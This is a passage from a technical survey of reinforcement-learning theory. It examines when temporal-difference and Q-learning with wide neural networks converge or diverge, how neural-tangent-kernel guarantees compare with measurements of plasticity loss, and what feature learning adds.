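Zanger and colleagues derive this limit, with a correction for a nonzero start, and build their uncertainty estimates on it. The inverse can exist even when some eigenvalues are negative, but training then never reaches the values the formula gives.

### Two states that make the weight explode

A classic counterexample from the 1990s has one weight w and two states with features 1 and 2, so their estimated values are w and 2w. All rewards are zero. The learner updates only on the transition from the first state to the second, with step size η:

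w ← w + η(γ·2w − w) = [1 + η(2γ − 1)]·w

The true values are zero, and w = 0 represents them exactly. But if γ is above 1/2, any other starting weight grows without bound. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, each update moves the first state's value towards its target but moves the target nearly twice as far, so the weight grows by 8% per update and is about 2,200 times as large after 100 updates.

With a reward of 1 on the transition, the formula for the limit gives w = 1/(1 − 2γ), which is −1.25 for γ = 0.9. This value is negative even though the reward is positive, and training moves w away from it.

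An infinitely wide ReLU network without a bias behaves in the same way on the inputs z and 2z, because doubling its input doubles its output. Scaling all inputs to length 1 removes this particular example but not the problem. Put four such inputs on an arc, 30° apart. Each of the two inner ones leads to its outer neighbour, and the learner has data on these two transitions only. The two-layer ReLU kernel is 0.500 at 0°, 0.361 at 30° and 0.167 at 60°. If the two TD errors are equal and opposite, they stay that way and grow at the rate

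γ(0.361 − 0.167) − (0.500 − 0.361) = 0.194γ − 0.139

which is positive when γ is above about 0.72. Any difference that the network learns between the two inner states becomes a larger difference between the outer ones, and the targets contain that larger difference.

### Why the policy's own data help

Suppose instead that the learner samples each pair as often as the policy visits it in the long run. Let e(z) be the difference between f(z) and the true value. On average, the TD error at z is e(z) minus γ times the expected error at the next pair. The next pair has the same long-run distribution as the current one, so its mean squared error is the same too. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

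E[e(z)·(e(z) − γe(z′))] ≥ (1 − γ)·E[e(z)²]

If the true value function lies in the RKHS, its squared distance from f in the RKHS norm falls at twice the rate on the left, so the distance never grows. If f starts at zero and the true value function has RKHS norm B, the mean squared error, averaged over training up to time t, is at most B²/(2(1 − γ)t). This holds for any kernel.

If the second state in the two-state example leads back to the first, the policy visits both equally often. The second transition changes w in proportion to 2(γ − 2)w, and the two transitions together change it in proportion to (4γ − 5)w, which moves w towards zero for every γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, training diverges only if more than 73% of the updates use the first transition.

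Learning from old data or from data that another policy collected has no such protection. Q-learning also lacks it, because it evaluates the greedy policy on data from an exploring one.

### Guarantees for finite networks

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, proved the first convergence rate for TD learning with a wide network. Their main theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network with m neurons. At each step, the learner draws an independent transition from the policy's long-run distribution and makes a TD update. If the weights have moved further than B from their starting values, it projects them back to that distance. It outputs the network with the weights averaged over all steps. The theorem assumes that the inputs do not cluster near any plane through the origin, which ensures that few neurons switch on or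 off during training.

After N updates, the mean squared distance from the function they call the global optimum is at most

16(B² + σ²)/((1 − γ)²√N)

plus a term of order B^(5/2)·m^(−1/4) for a wide network, where σ² bounds the noise of one update. With B = 1 and γ = 0.9, even without the noise, bringing the first term down to 0.01 takes about 26 billion updates. If the learner could compute the exact average update, √N would become N and 160,000 updates would be enough.

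The "global optimum" in the title is a function that equals the projection of its own Bellman backup onto the class of linearized networks whose weights lie within B of their initial values. It need not be the true value function. Its root-mean-square distance from the true values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times that of the closest function in the class. With γ = 0.99, if the closest function is within 0.1 of the true values, the error is at most 10. More training does not reduce this error. It is zero only if the true value function lies in the class, which in the infinite-width limit means that the true value function has RKHS norm at most B.

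Cayci, Satpathi and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Complexity and Overparameterization Bounds for Temporal Difference Learning*, assume that the true value function lies in such a class and calculate how much width is needed. They limit the distance each neuron can move to R/√m, instead of limiting the total distance. This prevents a few neurons from moving far, so a width of order 1/ε² is enough for an error of order ε. A variant that stops training early instead of limiting movement needs a width of order 1/ε⁶.

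Their constants are explicit, so we can calculate the required width. In their set-up with γ = 0.9, values can be as large as 9. About half the neurons are active on any input, so representing such values requires a norm bound of at least 18. With six input coordinates, ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 1%, the theorem then requires about a trillion neurons and guarantees a long-run error of at most 0.3. A trillion neurons is still far fewer than the 10^80 that NOVI's theorem requires for a small experiment.

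Ke, Wen and Zhang (2024), in *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, improve the rate at which the squared error falls from 1/√N to 1/N. They allow any number of layers and data from a single run, in which successive samples depend on each other, but they require a smooth activation, which excludes the ReLU. The table converts all these results, along with one by Xu and Gu on Q-learning, to root-mean-square error, ignoring logarithmic factors and error from the function class.

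| Main theorem | Network | Neurons to halve the error | Updates to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | two layers, ReLU | 256 times as many | 16 times as many |
| Xu and Gu (Q-learning) | any depth, ReLU | 4,096 times | 16 times |
| Cayci and colleagues, early stopping | two layers, ReLU | 64 times | 64 times |
| Cayci and colleagues, limit per neuron | two layers, ReLU | 4 times | 16 times |
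| Ke, Wen and Zhang | any depth, smooth activation | 16 times | 4 times |

The proof of the faster rate in the last row assumes that, at every sufficiently large width, all nonzero eigenvalues of the average of φφᵀ are at least some positive constant λ₀. The error bound contains 1/λ₀². In the infinite-width limit, these are the eigenvalues of the kernel. If there are infinitely many, they fall towards zero and no positive λ₀ exists. With finitely many state-action pairs, λ₀ can be positive but tiny. For the ReLU kernel with D = 5 and a million pairs, the smallest eigenvalue is of order 10^(−7), which makes 1/λ₀² about 10^14. Smoother activations have even smaller eigenvalues.

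In their experiments, wider networks converged faster and reached smaller TD errors. But each state-action pair, or each grid cell, had its own input coordinate. Different inputs were therefore orthogonal, so a very wide network learns each value separately, as in tabular learning.

Ke, Wen and Zhang need λ₀ because a wide network has more weights than a finite environment has state-action pairs, so its gradient features cannot be linearly independent. Most earlier proofs for linear TD learning assumed independent features. *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption without changing the algorithm. With dependent features, many weight vectors solve the problem, but they all predict the same values, so Xie and colleagues measure the distance from the weights to the set of solutions. If the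 step sizes shrink as 1/t from a suitable starting size, the expected squared distance falls as (log t)/t. The result covers linear models with finitely many states, so it applies to a linearized network but not directly to the network itself.

### The extra condition for Q-learning

Q-learning replaces the next action in the target with the best one according to the current estimates. This maximum makes the differential equation nonlinear. Cai and colleagues obtain the same rate as for TD learning under an additional condition. For some ν > 0 and any two functions Q₁ and Q₂ in the linearized class,

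E[(Q₁(s,a) − Q₂(s,a))²] ≥ (γ + ν)² · E[(max over a′ of Q₁(s,a′) − max over a′ of Q₂(s,a′))²]

where the averages run over the exploring policy's data. The exploring policy must therefore notice most of any change in the greedy values.

Cai and colleagues call this assumption strong, and a simple example shows that it can rule out commonly used values of γ. With A actions, the exploring policy takes at least one of them with average probability 1/A or less. Let Q₂ be a function that ranks this action first in every state, and let Q₁ be the same function with c added to the value of that action. The left side is at most c²/A and the right side is (γ + ν)²c², so γ must be below 1/√A. The bound is 0.71 for two actions and 0.5 for four, while practical agents often use 0.99. The condition can hold for larger γ only if the function class is too small to contain such a pair.

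*A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation* (Xu and Gu, 2019) extends the result to deep ReLU networks and data from one continuous run, provided the influence of the starting state decays exponentially under the exploring policy. It uses a slightly stronger version of the same condition, which requires a matrix built from the average of φφᵀ to be strictly positive definite. In a finite environment, this is impossible once the network has more weights than there are state-action pairs, and the theorem requires a wide network.

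### Frozen targets

In practice, deep Q-learning computes its targets with a target network, a frozen copy of the network that the learner refreshes from time to time. Between refreshes the targets are constant, so training a very wide network is ordinary kernel regression, which always converges. If the learner trains fully between refreshes, each refresh multiplies the errors at the next pairs by γG′G⁻¹, and the sequence of refreshes converges when every eigenvalue of this matrix has absolute value below 1.

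In the two-state example, each refresh multiplies w by 2γ, so frozen targets diverge for the same discounts as plain TD learning. The threshold in the four-state example also stays at 0.72. Frozen targets can even cause divergence where plain TD learning converges. If the two features are 1 and −2, plain TD learning pulls w towards zero for every γ, but each full round with a frozen target multiplies w by −2γ. For γ above 1/2, w changes sign at every refresh and grows in magnitude. Refreshing the target before the regression has finished prevents this.

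St-Arnaud and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Che and co-authors that TD learning with periodically refreshed targets converges on a fixed dataset for linear models with more weights than data. The two-state example fits that description, so Che and co-authors must make further assumptions that exclude it.

Freezing the target also makes Q-learning easier to analyse, because the maximum in the target becomes a fixed number between refreshes. St-Arnaud and colleagues use this to extend the formula for kernel regression to a learner that keeps switching to new batches of data. From time t₀, when the learner starts on a new batch, until it switches to the next one,

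f(z) at time t = f₀(z) − g(z)ᵀG⁻¹(I − e^(−G(t−t₀)))·(f₀ − y)

Here f₀ is the network's function at time t₀, y holds the frozen targets, and G and g(z) refer to the current batch. In the last bracket, f₀ stands for the function's values on that batch. Chaining these formulas gives the function after any number of batches, and the computing time grows with the square of that number. The formula is exact in the infinite-width limit, but it does not rule out growth from one refresh to the next.

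The derivation assumes a deterministic environment, so that one observation of a transition is enough to determine the true target. St-Arnaud and colleagues tested the method in DoorKey, a MiniGrid task in which the agent must pick up a key and open a door to reach the goal. They added rewards for the intermediate steps and used the formula in place of a trained network. They kept the set of stored transitions fixed while training on several batches, refreshed the targets periodically and shortened the training time per batch as training went on. The loss jumped whenever new data arrived, then quickly fell back to nearly zero.

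The same paper compares agents with and without the solver that searches for informative state-action pairs. The table gives the average score over 100 episodes on an 8 × 8 grid after 1,000 learning steps. SQN is a version of deep Q-learning that chooses actions with a softmax instead of the maximum.

| Algorithm | Without solver | With solver |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 0.0 | 0.10 |
| SQN | 0.74 | 1.02 |

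SQN's standard deviations are above 0.2, so its improvement is not much larger than the spread. These scores measure exploration, not convergence, and the loss curve comes from a single small environment.

### Predicting and preventing divergence

The entries of G and G′ are inner products of gradients, so one can compute them for a finite network while it trains. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue and co-authors (2023) used the largest eigenvalue of γG′ − G as a warning sign of divergence. When it is positive, growth in the value estimates causes further growth. The risk is high with a fixed dataset, because the greedy policy may choose actions that are absent from the data, and no observed reward corrects their values. The paper also found that layer normalization, which rescales the activity within a layer, prevented much of this divergence.

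The linear equation shows why normalization helps and why it may not be enough on its own. Suppose every feature vector has length 1. In the direction of a unit vector v, a transition from φ to φ′ contributes

(v·φ)(γ·v·φ′ − v·φ)

to the growth rate of the weights. Since v·φ′ is at most 1 in absolute value, this is at most γ²/4. A penalty of (λ/2)‖W − W₀‖² on the weights subtracts λ from every growth rate. With normalized features and updates averaged over the data, λ = 1/4 therefore rules out divergence for every dataset and every γ below 1, at the price of pulling the values towards their starting point. In the four-state example with γ = 0.9, a penalty of 0.02 is enough.

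Without normalization, no single penalty works, because the growth rate is limited only by the size of the features. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici et al., 2024) combines normalization with a weight penalty to prove that TD learning can be stable without a target network, even on data from another policy.

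## Do neural networks in practice behave as the theory assumes?

The guarantees for wide networks use the gradients of a network's output as features and assume that these features stay fixed during training. We can test this by computing the gradients in a real network at different points in training. The matrix of their inner products on a sample of inputs is called the empirical NTK. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) defines a network as learning features if its empirical NTK changes noticeably during training, and as learning useful features if the kernel also becomes better aligned with the task. In deep reinforcement learning, the kernel does change, often in ways that make further learning harder.

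### Plasticity loss

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn new targets. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines plasticity loss as occurring when training improves a network less effectively than it would improve a randomly initialized one.

A network in the lazy regime cannot lose plasticity, because its kernel matrix stays fixed. However long it has trained on old targets, each component of its error on new targets shrinks at the same rate as in a new network. According to St-Arnaud and colleagues, the NTK of an infinitely wide deep ReLU network also has strictly positive eigenvalues, so the network can fit any new targets. A real network that loses plasticity must therefore have left the lazy regime.

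In a lazy two-layer ReLU network, every input keeps about half the neurons active. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a different pattern in DQN and Rainbow, two standard value-based agents. When their environment keeps changing, they learn poorly and only a tiny fraction of their units still produce nonzero outputs. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents trained only on data from their current policy also lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning. Several remedies from other settings failed in these agents, and some did worse than no remedy.

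### How the kernel moves

*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) measured the kernels of Q-networks with one to four hidden layers and 32 to 256 units, the usual sizes for controlling simulated robots. It measured them only at random initialization, so the results describe the kernel that the theory assumes but not how training changes it.

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that, on tasks with frequent rewards, networks trained by TD learning generalized less between states than randomly initialized networks or networks trained by policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a way to measure this. The researcher samples transitions from the agent's stored data, records how an update on each one changes the values at the others, and counts the singular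 values of the resulting matrix that are not close to zero. In a lazy network, this matrix is the kernel matrix with each column multiplied by a TD error, so its rank would stay the same throughout training as long as no TD error is exactly zero.

Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found a change in the opposite direction in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*. They trained PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, on five levels of the video game Starpilot in turn, for two million steps each, and computed the policy network's empirical NTK at every iteration. The NTK's approximate rank fell during training, while its off-diagonal entries grew sharply.

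The pair of inputs 60° apart shows why this slows learning. Under the two-layer ReLU kernel, the difference between their outputs has eigenvalue 1/3. If training raised the off-diagonal entries from 1/6 to 0.49, that eigenvalue would fall to 0.01, and the network would take 33 times as long to learn the difference between their targets.

Tang and colleagues counteract this with a penalty on churn, the change an update causes in the outputs for inputs outside the training batch. For a small step η, the churn at z is about −η times the average of k(z,zᵢ)δᵢ over the batch, where δᵢ is the error at zᵢ. The penalty therefore reduces the off-diagonal entries, and the rank stayed high when they used it. The table gives PPO's average return while training on a sequence of tasks, summed over environments.

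| Version of PPO | Four control problems | Sixteen video games |
|---|---|---|
| One network throughout | −1,157 | 55 |
| New network for every task | −147 | 71 |
| Penalty on distance from starting weights | −244 | 73 |
| Penalty on churn | −221 | 102 |

NOVI uses the penalty on distance from the starting weights to keep its network close to the linearization. This penalty recovers most of the lost performance on the simple control problems but falls well behind the churn penalty on the games. Tang and colleagues suggest that this may be because complex solutions lie far from the starting weights. On the games, the churn penalty also beats starting afresh for every task. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that networks also lose plasticity within a single task, since the policy and its data keep changing.

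These measurements come from a policy network trained with PPO, which does not use Q-learning. Lyle and colleagues give the clearest examples of a collapsed kernel, though these are from supervised problems. Together with the 2022 results, these findings show that the kernel changes, but the direction of change depends on the algorithm and the task. Other measures make the results harder to interpret. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, cites 2021 work that attributes a falling rank of the learned features directly to TD learning.

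### Why value learning moves the weights

One cause is the size of the targets. In the two-layer network with 2m neurons, raising the output at one input by 1 moves each active neuron by √(2/m). With 256 neurons that is 0.125, which is small compared with a starting length of about 1. But an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step has values of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99. Raising the output by that much moves each active neuron by 12.5, and keeping the movement at 0.1 would take about four million neurons.

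Lyle and colleagues isolated this effect in a supervised problem by training networks on random targets plus a constant and then giving them new targets. The larger the constant, the worse the networks learned afterwards, even though nothing had changed during the first phase. After a few hundred steps on targets with a large mean, the empirical NTK was close to a diagonal matrix plus a rank-one matrix. A DQN agent with γ = 0.99 kept its plasticity in a simple test task when they replaced regression with classification over a grid of possible values, which avoids large outputs.

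Another cause is that the agent keeps training the same network. Proofs that gradient descent fits a wide network require the kernel to be well-conditioned at the start and to change little afterwards. Random initialization meets the first requirement, but Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* that each round of value learning starts from the previous round's solution. Their argument shows that the usual guarantee no longer applies, but it doesn't prove that the rank must fall.

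Wu and colleagues also show that gradients shrink as data accumulates. After k episodes, the newest episode makes up 1/k of the stored data. At the last step of the episode, the targets do not depend on any estimate, so the gradient at the start of round k is 1/k times the gradient on the newest episode alone. This would be harmless in a lazy network, where the loss is convex in the weights and a small gradient means that little remains to learn. When features change during training, however, a small gradient can also leave the network stuck near a saddle point. Wu and colleagues therefore sample recent transitions more often, which improved three standard algorithms on robot and Atari tasks.

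### Theory that lets the features move

In the mean-field regime, neurons' weights change noticeably during training however wide the network is. Theorists describe a two-layer network in this regime by the distribution of its neurons' weights. The output is linear in this distribution but not in the weights, and training gradually changes the distribution.

*Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?* (2020) applies this idea to value learning. It proves that TD learning and Q-learning with a very wide two-layer network minimize the mean-squared projected Bellman error, which measures how far the value function is from the closest approximation to its Bellman backup in the function class. The error falls at a sublinear rate, and the features converge to the best ones for the problem, whereas in the earlier theorem of Cai and colleagues they stay where they started.

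This result bounds only an average error, so it gives no exploration guarantee. An optimistic bonus would have to use the changing features, but the proof for LSVI-UCB relies on fixed features. If the features change, an old entry in the matrix Λ no longer describes the same direction, and two actions that once had similar features may no longer have them. If the features changed n times during a run and the agent discarded its old matrix each time, the elliptical potential lemma would apply to each period separately, and the bound on the sum of bonuses would grow by a factor of √n. The confidence bound would also have to hold for every new set of features, which is the hard part of learning in low-rank MDPs.

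Some regret bounds cover networks outside the lazy regime. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2022 result by Liu, Viano and Cevher for deep ReLU networks. The result assumes that Bellman backups are smooth apart from occasional spikes and jumps. The regret is sublinear, and its exponent improves as smoothness grows relative to dimension. But the agent explores by taking random actions, so the bound is useful only where random actions reach the important states, which they do not in the combination lock.

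### A target that defeats every fixed kernel

There is a proof in supervised learning that letting features change during training can help a great deal. Suppose the input has 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates, and the target is the product of four of them plus the sum of the squares of those four. The learner does not know which four matter.

A kernel method trained on n examples predicts with a weighted sum of the n functions k(z,zᵢ). The inputs determine these functions, and the targets affect only the weights. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four coordinates, and the products for different choices are uncorrelated. On average over these choices, n functions can therefore explain at most a fraction n/(41 billion) of the product's variance. Explaining half of it takes at least 20 billion examples, whichever kernel the learner fixes in advance.

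Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi proved in *Neural Networks Can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) that a two-layer network needs far fewer examples. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, about D²r + D·r^p examples are enough to learn a polynomial of degree p that depends on r directions in a D-dimensional space. In this case, that is about 4.3 million examples.

The method first takes one very large gradient step on the hidden weights. On average, this step moves each neuron's weights in the direction found by multiplying its starting weights by the matrix of the target's mean second derivatives. In the example, only the squares contribute to this matrix, and its only nonzero entries belong to the four relevant coordinates. After the step, every neuron responds mainly to those four, so fitting the output weights is a small problem. The D² in the bound comes from estimating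 the D × D matrix. Without the squares, the mean second derivatives would all be zero, and the step would give no information about which coordinates are relevant.

Networks show a similar gap on simpler tasks. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), a network has to decide whether two inputs are the same. A lazy network needs a lot of training data, and how much it needs depends strongly on the input dimension. A network that learns features reaches the best possible accuracy once it has seen enough different symbols.

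### The missing counterpart in reinforcement learning

When H = 1, the Q-function is the reward function, so the polynomial example also applies to estimating it. This case involves no learned targets or multi-step exploration.

The closest result for longer episodes is in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They construct environments with two actions in which rewards and transition densities depend on unknown quadratic functions of a state with D_S coordinates. At first, the agent acts at random and updates a two-layer ReLU network with one TD step after each batch of episodes. It then follows the greedy policy for the rest of the run.

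Only the last step gives an informative reward, and under random actions every earlier Q-value is constant. Learning still spreads backwards because the targets take a maximum. If the two actions in a state have estimated values c + βg and c − βg, where g is the hidden quadratic function, the maximum is c + β|g|. This is correlated with g, so even a rough estimate gives the previous step something to learn from. The regret is of order D_S³·H^(1/3)·K^(2/3), up to logarithms, the same power of K that Liu and co-authors obtain for smooth functions. Their guarantee of this rate requires about 10^30 episodes with D_S = 10 in place of d = 10, H = 10, a failure probability of 1% and unspecified constants set to 1.

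Li and colleagues also compare a full update with one that changes only the output weights and biases. The full update captures the quadratic signal 2(D_S + 1) times as strongly, or 22 times for D_S = 10. The comparison shows that training the hidden layer helps, but not that a trained network differs from the NTK. Their network has the 1/√m scaling, so each neuron moves very little when m is large. In the infinite-width limit, the response to the first update is exactly the NTK applied to the target. The partial update corresponds to a different fixed kernel, that of the output weights alone.

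Fixed features are enough for these environments. Each environment is a linear MDP whose features are a constant and the action's sign times each product of two coordinates, which makes at most 56 features for D_S = 10. LSVI-UCB therefore has regret of order √K on them, which grows more slowly than K^(2/3). A true counterpart would need an environment where every fixed feature map of moderate size fails but a trained network still explores efficiently.

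### What survives of the fixed-kernel picture

The NTK is still useful as a local description. The change in a network's outputs after one small update depends on the kernel at that moment, not on what the kernel was earlier. This is why the empirical NTK can be used to predict when values will diverge, and why it has become a common diagnostic for plasticity. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) defines the kernel's rank as the number of singular values needed to account for 99% of the sum of their squares. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* and *SPHERE* base new network designs and training methods on related measures. These uses don't require the kernel to stay fixed, but NOVI's guarantee does, because NOVI combines gradients from the whole run in one matrix.

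The unrealistic widths may come from loose proofs, so they are a weaker objection than they first appear. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) shows that, in lazy training, a network of width n stays within about 1/√n of its linearization, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. But width alone does not make training lazy. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024), a tutorial, explains how to scale a network so that it keeps learning features even at infinite width, and argues that this limit probably describes practical networks better than the NTK does. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also describes practical networks as often far from the kernel limit, and notes that feature learning helps most when the initial kernel suits the task poorly.

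Normalization might bring wide networks closer to the theory. Lyle and colleagues found that layer normalization improved value-based agents modestly across 57 Atari games and helped another algorithm much more on humanoid robots. But a network can remain trainable while its features change, so better scores do not show that the kernel stayed fixed. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) tests this more directly in supervised learning by training the full network up to some point, then training only its linearization from there. If the kernel has stopped changing, this gives nearly the same result as continuing to train the full network. Running this test on normalized value networks would show when, if ever, the fixed-kernel equations begin to apply.

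Slow rates in high dimension are weaker evidence about how networks learn. Agents learn to control the dog robot from far less data than even the best kernel guarantee requires. But that guarantee covers the hardest functions in the kernel's space, and the robot's value function may be much easier to learn. The gap could therefore come from features that change during training, an easy value function, or both, and scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.
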